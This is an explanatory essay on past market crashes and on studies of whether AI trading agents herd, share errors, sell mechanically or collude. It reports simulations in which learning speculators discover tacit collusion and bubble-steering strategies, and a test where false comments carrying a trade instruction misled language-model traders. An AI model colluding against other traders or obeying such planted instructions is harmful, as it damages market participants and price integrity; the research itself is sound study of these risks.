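Critics dispute the regulators' account. CME, which runs the futures exchange, pointed out that the program accounted for less than 9 per cent of trading while it ran and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were recovering. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on how trading was split between many markets. They argue that the seller had fewer buyers because traders who normally keep futures prices in line with those of matching funds stopped doing so.

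American prosecutors later blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders in the E-mini that day and cancelled them before anyone could accept them. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. Trading software often treats many waiting sell orders as a sign that prices will fall, so fake orders can create a forecast that lowers the price. But Sarao had used the same trick on many days without a crash. The large sale, the fake orders and traders' worries about Greek debt probably all contributed, and the evidence doesn't show what would have happened if any one of them had been absent.

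### Sharing a view without sharing a model

People can crowd into the same trade without using the same software. Danielsson and Shin describe how, in the summer of 1998, many commentators expected the dollar to rise to 150 or even 200 yen by the end of the year. Acting on this forecast, hedge funds, banks and some companies borrowed yen at low interest rates and bought dollar assets. When the dollar slipped, those with large loans had to sell dollars and buy back yen, which made the dollar fall further. It dropped from 131 yen to 112 on 7 and 8 October.

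A fund that bet on AI went through a similar collapse in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness on the ideas in his widely read essay about the future of AI. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the fund had $1.5 billion. By the summer of 2026 it had $45 billion, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), though *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) says only that it had amassed well over $20 billion.

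The fund had invested mainly in companies that make memory chips or run data centres, and had reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own and $300 of loans, all invested in shares. If the shares fall 10 per cent, it has $360 of shares and $60 of its own money. To return to $3 of loans for each $1 of its own, it must sell $120 of shares, a third of what it has left, and repay loans with the proceeds. A 25 per cent fall would leave it with none of its own money.

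That July, investors grew worried about how much companies were spending on AI, and some memory shares fell by about 30 per cent. Banks demanded more collateral from Situational Awareness, and it sold shares to raise the money, which lowered prices further. Roytburg also reports that rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and bet against those shares, expecting it to have to sell. Their bets helped to make that forecast come true, as happened in 1987 when institutions sold ahead of the portfolio insurers. In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run.

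The fund sold most of its publicly traded shares to the investment firm Citadel, at more than 10 per cent below their market value. It had lost 67 per cent in a month but survived. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* compares the fund to Archegos, a firm that collapsed in 2021 after borrowing heavily to buy a few shares. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reports that the SEC subpoenaed major banks in August about the fund's trading, but notes that an inquiry doesn't mean anyone is the focus of an investigation.

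Future Nexus' *The Real AI Risk Isn’t Superintelligence. It’s Sameness* (2026), an opinion article, argues that AI agents were not needed for the episode, because people who had read the same essay bought the same shares with borrowed money. In partial support, Zuckerman and colleagues report that other investors closely followed the fund's moves, and that shares in its portfolio rose once news of the sale came out, as one would expect if fear of forced selling had been holding them down. The evidence for the borrowing is much stronger than the evidence for the shared belief. None of these reports shows how many other investors held the same shares because of the essay, or how much of the fall came from forced sales.

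### What AI traders might change

These crashes show that traders can buy or sell together for reasons that have little to do with their forecasts. Requiring funds to use different forecasting models might have helped in August 2007, because the funds would have held different shares, but it would have done nothing about portfolio insurance, which needed no forecast of prices. The crashes can't show whether AI systems behave more alike than people, because the software of 1987, 2007 and 2010 followed much simpler rules than today's models do, and nobody has reported that AI agents made the decisions at Situational Awareness. Experiments that give AI traders and people the same task can test that question more directly.

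A more capable trader could make a crash smaller by recognising forced selling and buying the shares cheaply. But the investors who recognised it in October 1987 and July 2026 often chose to sell before the forced sellers did, because that was profitable too. Besides a good forecast, buying early requires money that lenders can't demand back. A fund that correctly predicted the rebound of 10 August 2007 would still have missed it if its lender had made it sell the day before. AI agents trading with borrowed money would face the same demand from lenders, and could sell faster to meet it.

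Testing a trading model only on calm years means testing it on years when m was small or nothing set off the selling. Danielsson and Shin recommend that banks' stress tests include other traders' reactions instead of assuming that everything else stays the same. A fund could do part of this itself by calculating its losses if every similar fund cut its positions by a fifth on the same day. A regulator could go further with an exercise like the Bank of England's imaginary market shock, and ask firms how much their rules and lenders would force them to sell after falls of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Such a survey, if held in the summer of 1987, could have found that each 1 per cent fall would trigger more than $1 billion of sales. Regulators could ask the owners of AI agents the same questions, but an agent that decides afresh each time has no written selling rule, so its owner would have to run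 it through simulated falls to answer them.

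## Do AI traders behave alike?

Suppose ten AI traders sell the same share on the same morning. Each may have seen the others selling and ignored its own evidence that the share was cheap, which is herding. They may all have misread the same news story, which is a shared error. They may have learned that moving the price together is more profitable than competing, which is collusion even if nobody told them to cooperate. Or a small fall in the price may have triggered the risk limits in their software, which is mechanical selling. The sales would look the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ.

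Researchers usually study one of these at a time and rarely give people the same task as the AI. That makes it hard to tell whether replacing people with AI would make traders more likely to move together.

### Following the crowd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee, has the best direct comparison of human and AI traders. They used AI agents to repeat a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. The price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee averaged the results for four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.

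In one version of the game, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following your own signal is always best. The AI agents followed theirs in 61 per cent of decisions and the professionals in 46 per cent. In another version, the price adjusts too slowly to earlier trades, so following the crowd can be profitable. There the AI agents followed their own signals in 97 per cent of decisions and never herded. The professionals followed theirs in 51 per cent, but herded in only about 6 per cent. Most of the gap between the two groups came from professionals who chose not to trade on one or both signals.

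The agents acted independently partly by mistake. In one round, four traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if the earlier trades carried no information. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the agents herded in 47 per cent of decisions and their average payoff almost quadrupled. A firm that tunes its agents for profit would probably get similar behaviour, so AI traders may herd more in practice than they did in the basic experiment.

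The experiment also gave each trader a separate signal, so traders who relied on their own signals would make different mistakes. Real agents may all read the same news, in which case they could all make the same mistake even if each ignored the crowd. One of Hansen and Lee's variations suggests how this might happen. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the agents followed their signals 98.5 per cent of the time. When the colours were swapped, they did so only 51 per cent of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on bad news and sold on good.

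### Running from a fund

Investors may also rush to sell because they expect others to. The European Central Bank bulletin *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated mutual fund that can fail if too many of its AI investors withdraw. Some investors used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action from past payoffs. Others were language models that reasoned from a written description.

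All the Q-learners withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive everyone leaving. Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. Suppose staying in the fund pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, while withdrawing always pays 1. Staying is worth 1.8 on average. If a learner starts with that estimate and gives half the weight to its latest result, one failure would cut the estimate to 0.9. From then on it would withdraw every time and never find out that staying is usually better. Investors can all make this error without copying one another, because it comes from the way the algorithms learn.

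The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund's condition was middling, some withdrew and others stayed, even though they were identical and had the same instructions. As in a bank run, the sensible choice depended on what the others would do, and the models predicted this differently. Traders that use the same model therefore won't necessarily act alike.

Anand and colleagues then gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. Although their information now differed, the models' beliefs converged and they took the same action, because each had a reason to choose one outcome over the other. The added information did not affect the Q-learners' behaviour. No people played this game, so the results can't show whether either kind of AI is more prone to runs than human investors are.

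### Making the same mistakes

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether different language models trade alike. They gave seven models 64 scenarios with varying prices, trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They estimated how strongly each model traded on the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared the models on the trading that this gap didn't explain.

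That unexplained part of their trading was more similar between more capable models, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over a very large number of models would remove only about half of its variance, so using several vendors would give a market less variety than it seems to. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could change the result. The unexplained trading also isn't all error, since two models that both responded sensibly to a trend would look alike too.

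Ross and colleagues then put language models in a simulated market for one share, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price followed the share's true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. The result reversed when every agent received eight comments each round saying that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With these comments, the price in a market of only language models was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time.

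The false comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the agents were partly doing what they were told. People might have believed the comments too, but Ross and colleagues didn't test human traders.

### Learning to collude

Traders trained by reinforcement learning can also learn habits that benefit them at other people's expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that have private information about a share's value and learn by trial and error how much to trade.

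Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at 100 is worth 110, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys about 3.3 units, the price rises to 106.7 and each makes about 11. If each buys only 2.5, the price rises to 105 and each makes 12.5. But either could make about 14 by buying 3.75 while the other still bought 2.5, so the arrangement would ordinarily collapse.

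Dou and colleagues' speculators learned to sustain collusion without communicating. When other trades add little noise to the price, they use a price trigger: they hold back until the price suggests that one of them has bought too much, then trade aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. When prices are too noisy for that, the algorithms stop trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses, much as the Q-learners abandoned the mutual fund. Goldstein (2026) calls the price trigger "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". Both mechanisms make the market less liquid and cause prices to reflect less of what the speculators know.

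Speculators who trade less are unlikely to cause a crash, but *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a later paper by the same economists, describes a form of collusion that could. Its speculators can anticipate how today's trades will affect tomorrow's prices. They share the market with trend followers, who buy after prices rise, and with arbitrageurs who don't have enough money to correct every mistake. Suppose two speculators steer the price for profit by buying a share worth 100 at an average price of 102. Their buying raises the price and attracts trend followers, who push it to 110, and the speculators sell to them at an average of 107. They can do the same in reverse with a falling price.

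The plan is hard to keep to, because once the price is far from the share's value, each speculator wants to sell before the other. And if the bubble never forms, it is difficult to punish whoever failed to buy. Even so, the simulated speculators discovered such strategies by themselves, and these strategies destabilised the market when trend following was strong. Both papers assume a few informed speculators who interact repeatedly. Neither shows how often real markets are like this, or whether human speculators in the same position would collude less.

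### Selling because the rules require it

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage many clients' savings. The agents form opinions about 20 American shares and adjust each client's portfolio to match. Half of them also sell when volatility rises, and 30 per cent halve a client's holdings after a loss of 15 per cent. The agents are simple formulas, but Kohli bases the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real language models, including those by Ross and colleagues.

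Similar opinions cancel out far less than independent ones, as with the 100 shops that ordered from one factory. In September 2026, one company had about 80 per cent of worldwide chatbot use. With that market share, Kohli's assumptions give the agents' opinions an average correlation of about 0.49, so even millions of agents have only as much variety as about two independent investors. If providers split the market equally, the equivalent would rise to only 3.5 independent investors.

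In the simulation, more concentration didn't make large market-wide falls any worse. Their size depended on how much money the agents managed and how quickly they acted. When the agents managed 5 per cent of the market, they lowered the share index by at least 1.4 per cent in the worst hundredth of five-day periods. At 15 per cent of the market, the figure was 2.2 per cent. Agents that checked risk every day caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month.

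An agent's opinions mostly move money from one share to another, whereas its risk limits make it sell everything at once. This assumes that each client keeps a roughly fixed proportion of savings in shares unless a risk limit forces a sale. If a popular chatbot told everyone to move into cash, the concentration of agents among a few providers would matter a great deal. Kohli tested a similar case by making one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic for five days. The index fell by 1.05 per cent when that provider had 80 per cent of the agents, but by only 0.19 per cent when it was one of ten equal providers. When all the providers made the mistake, the index fell by 1.2 to 1.3 per cent however concentrated the market was.

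Kohli also tested several remedies, with these effects on the size of the worst falls:

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | About 0 |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each order over five days | −24% |
| A moderate cap on the agents' combined trading | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
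| Spread orders, the cap and different settings together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients, whereas the noise cost them the equivalent of about 2.3 per cent a year through needless trading. Giving agents different settings worked best when their selling rule responded to volatility, and spreading orders worked best when it responded to losses.

Kohli added such agents to past share prices to see what they might have done in real crises. With 10 per cent of the market, they would have made the 2020 fall about 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points with the combined remedy. In 2008 they would have made the low point slightly higher, because they sold early and bought back before prices reached bottom. These replays leave out other investors' strategies. Some investors might have bought from the agents at low prices, and others might have sold ahead of them, as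 institutions did in 1987.

### Feedback and growing dependence

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, argue that shared signals are dangerous when prices also affect what companies are worth. Suppose a share is priced 10 below its true value, which makes it more expensive for the company to borrow. If that lowers the company's value by 2.8, the feedback, β, is 0.28. Their measure of amplification is

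M = 1/(1 − r), with r = φρβ/λ.

φ is the proportion of investors using AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, and λ is how far an order moves the price. M has the same form as the selling multiplier in past crashes. If β is zero, M is 1, so shared signals make prices more volatile but don't amplify losses. Meng and Chen estimate that φ is 0.70, ρ is 0.60 and β is 0.28, and conclude that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger.

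These numbers deserve little weight. Meng and Chen estimate β from how long prices stay away from measures of companies' value, and they acknowledge that investors who learn slowly would produce the same pattern. Dividing by λ also implies that amplification is strongest where orders move prices least, the opposite of what one would expect. The paper describes λ both as price impact and as market depth, although orders have little impact in a deep market.

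Meng and Chen's account of dependence doesn't need that formula. People who rely on AI get less practice at judging investments, so their own judgement gets worse and the AI looks better. In their simulation, the shift to AI took about 8 years, but the shift back took more than 15 after the pressure to use AI had gone. If a regulator waits for a crisis before requiring more human judgement, investors may have little of that skill left.

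Limiting how much weight an institution could give to AI was the most effective single remedy in the simulation, reducing volatility by 26 per cent. More varied signals helped modestly. Slowing trading made matters worse, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower traders couldn't replace them. This seems to contradict Kohli, but Kohli's agents spread out orders they would have placed anyway, and none of them left the market.

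### When the chatbot goes down

ChatGPT outages provide evidence from real markets, because they suddenly remove a source of advice that many investors share. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 and compared trading in 2,340 American shares with the same times of day over the previous five trading days. Small investors traded 5.6 per cent less during outages. Share prices also moved together less, with the strongest market-wide pattern explaining 11 per cent of price movements during outages and 17 per cent at other times. The market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the part specific to each company.

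WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades began to match AI readings of sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that the match weakened during outages. Losing a chatbot for an hour or two should have changed little if it only repeated what investors already thought. CUHK Business School quotes a researcher who studied investors' questions to a chatbot and concluded that AI mostly echoes existing market sentiment. Even so, repeating that sentiment to many investors at once can make their trades more alike. Short sellers had followed similar signals for years, so some professionals may have been trading alike long before chatbots.

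He concludes that ChatGPT makes small investors overreact together. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used the same method and reached a more favourable conclusion. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6 per cent during eight major outages in 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where they did the research. Cheng and colleagues found, as He did, that volatility and trading costs fell, but they attribute this to the loss of well-informed traders. Market makers charge more when they suspect that their customers know something they don't, so trading gets cheaper when those customers leave.

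Later prices can help decide between these explanations, because price changes caused by good information should last, while those caused by overreaction should reverse. He found that prices tended to reverse within five days of heavy selling by small investors, and did so less after outages, though most of the differences were only marginally significant. Prices did not reverse after heavy buying, and heavy buying predicted later gains less well during outages. Both results fit Cheng and colleagues' explanation better. ChatGPT may have helped people choose what to buy while making them sell too readily.

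The sample in He's study has more than 1.5 million observations, but they come from only 21 outages, a small number for measuring market-wide volatility. The fall in volatility also seems large for a 5.6 per cent drop in small investors' trading. Professionals who use ChatGPT may account for some of the fall, but He couldn't see who was using the chatbot or what it told them.

Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on who uses AI and for what. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds that adopted AI earned 2 to 4 per cent a year more than those that didn't, mainly by analysing information about particular companies. Funds that use AI to find different facts about different companies needn't trade alike. *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written posts improved pricing on Seeking Alpha, which has editors, but amplified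 uninformed trading on Reddit's WallStreetBets forum.

He also cites research by Even-Tov and colleagues, which found that during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, the correlation across investors' holdings rose and their portfolios became more volatile. That seems to contradict He, but ChatGPT may only have helped each person hold a wider range of shares, and well-diversified investors can still all own the same shares.

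### Why the results differ

Hansen and Lee found that AI herds less than people, and He found that people who share a chatbot trade more alike. Both findings can be right, because an AI adviser can stop people from copying one another and still give them all the same information. In the laboratory, each agent received a separate signal, so relying on it led to varied decisions. In ordinary trading, millions of people could ask the same model about the same news.

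Findings on varied models differ largely because the simulated traders can buy different things. Ross and colleagues' market and Meng and Chen's basic model each have only one stock, so every shared opinion pushes the whole market up or down. Kohli's market has 20, so most shared opinions only move money between stocks. Real investors can move money between stocks or in and out of the market. Which matters more probably changes in a crisis, when the main question is often whether to own stocks at all.

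A cap on any one provider's share would therefore mainly protect against a fault at that provider. It would do little about an error that all the leading models make, and almost nothing about mechanical selling. Regulators could address mechanical selling more cheaply by requiring wealth managers to vary their clients' risk settings and spread out large sales. Neither measure is aimed at collusion. To address that, regulators would need to watch how traders respond to one another's orders. Speed limits that apply only to some traders look riskier, since those traders may leave when buyers are most needed.

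### What trading records would have to show

Meng and Chen also examined American fund managers' quarterly reports of their holdings. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, the average similarity between managers rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. Many managers buying shares in the same large technology companies could produce such a small rise without AI. Quarterly reports also don't show when a manager sells shares and buys them back between reporting dates.

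To tell the four kinds of common movement apart, researchers would need time-stamped orders and positions for each account. They would also need to know which model advised the account, what information the model had, and whether a risk limit triggered the trade. Mechanical sales would cluster at preset limits whatever the model forecast. Colluding speculators would trade less than their information justified, then turn aggressive after an unexpected price move. To separate herding from shared errors, researchers could give a copy of the agent the same information but hide other traders' activity. If the copy did not sell, the original had been herding. If the copy still sold, and other models made the same wrong forecast, the error was shared.

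LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (2026) describes a study that uses outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. With account records, researchers could also use such outages to check whether one provider's customers no longer traded alike when it failed, while other providers' customers traded as before.

Supervisors could start with less data. Kohli proposes that platforms combine their clients' trades in encrypted form, so that a regulator sees only the total. In 240 simulated markets, a measure based on such totals and public prices explained 56 per cent of the variation in later extreme falls, while the concentration of providers explained none. The total would show how much AI agents were selling together but not why, so supervisors would still need detailed records from a sample of accounts.

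To compare AI with human advice, a large broker could randomly offer some clients an AI adviser and others a human one, with the same risk limits, and record every order for at least a year. If the AI group's orders were more alike than the human group's on ordinary days, shared advice would be the likely cause. If they became more alike only after sharp falls, the broker could check how many clients had reached a risk limit and how many had asked the AI what to do.
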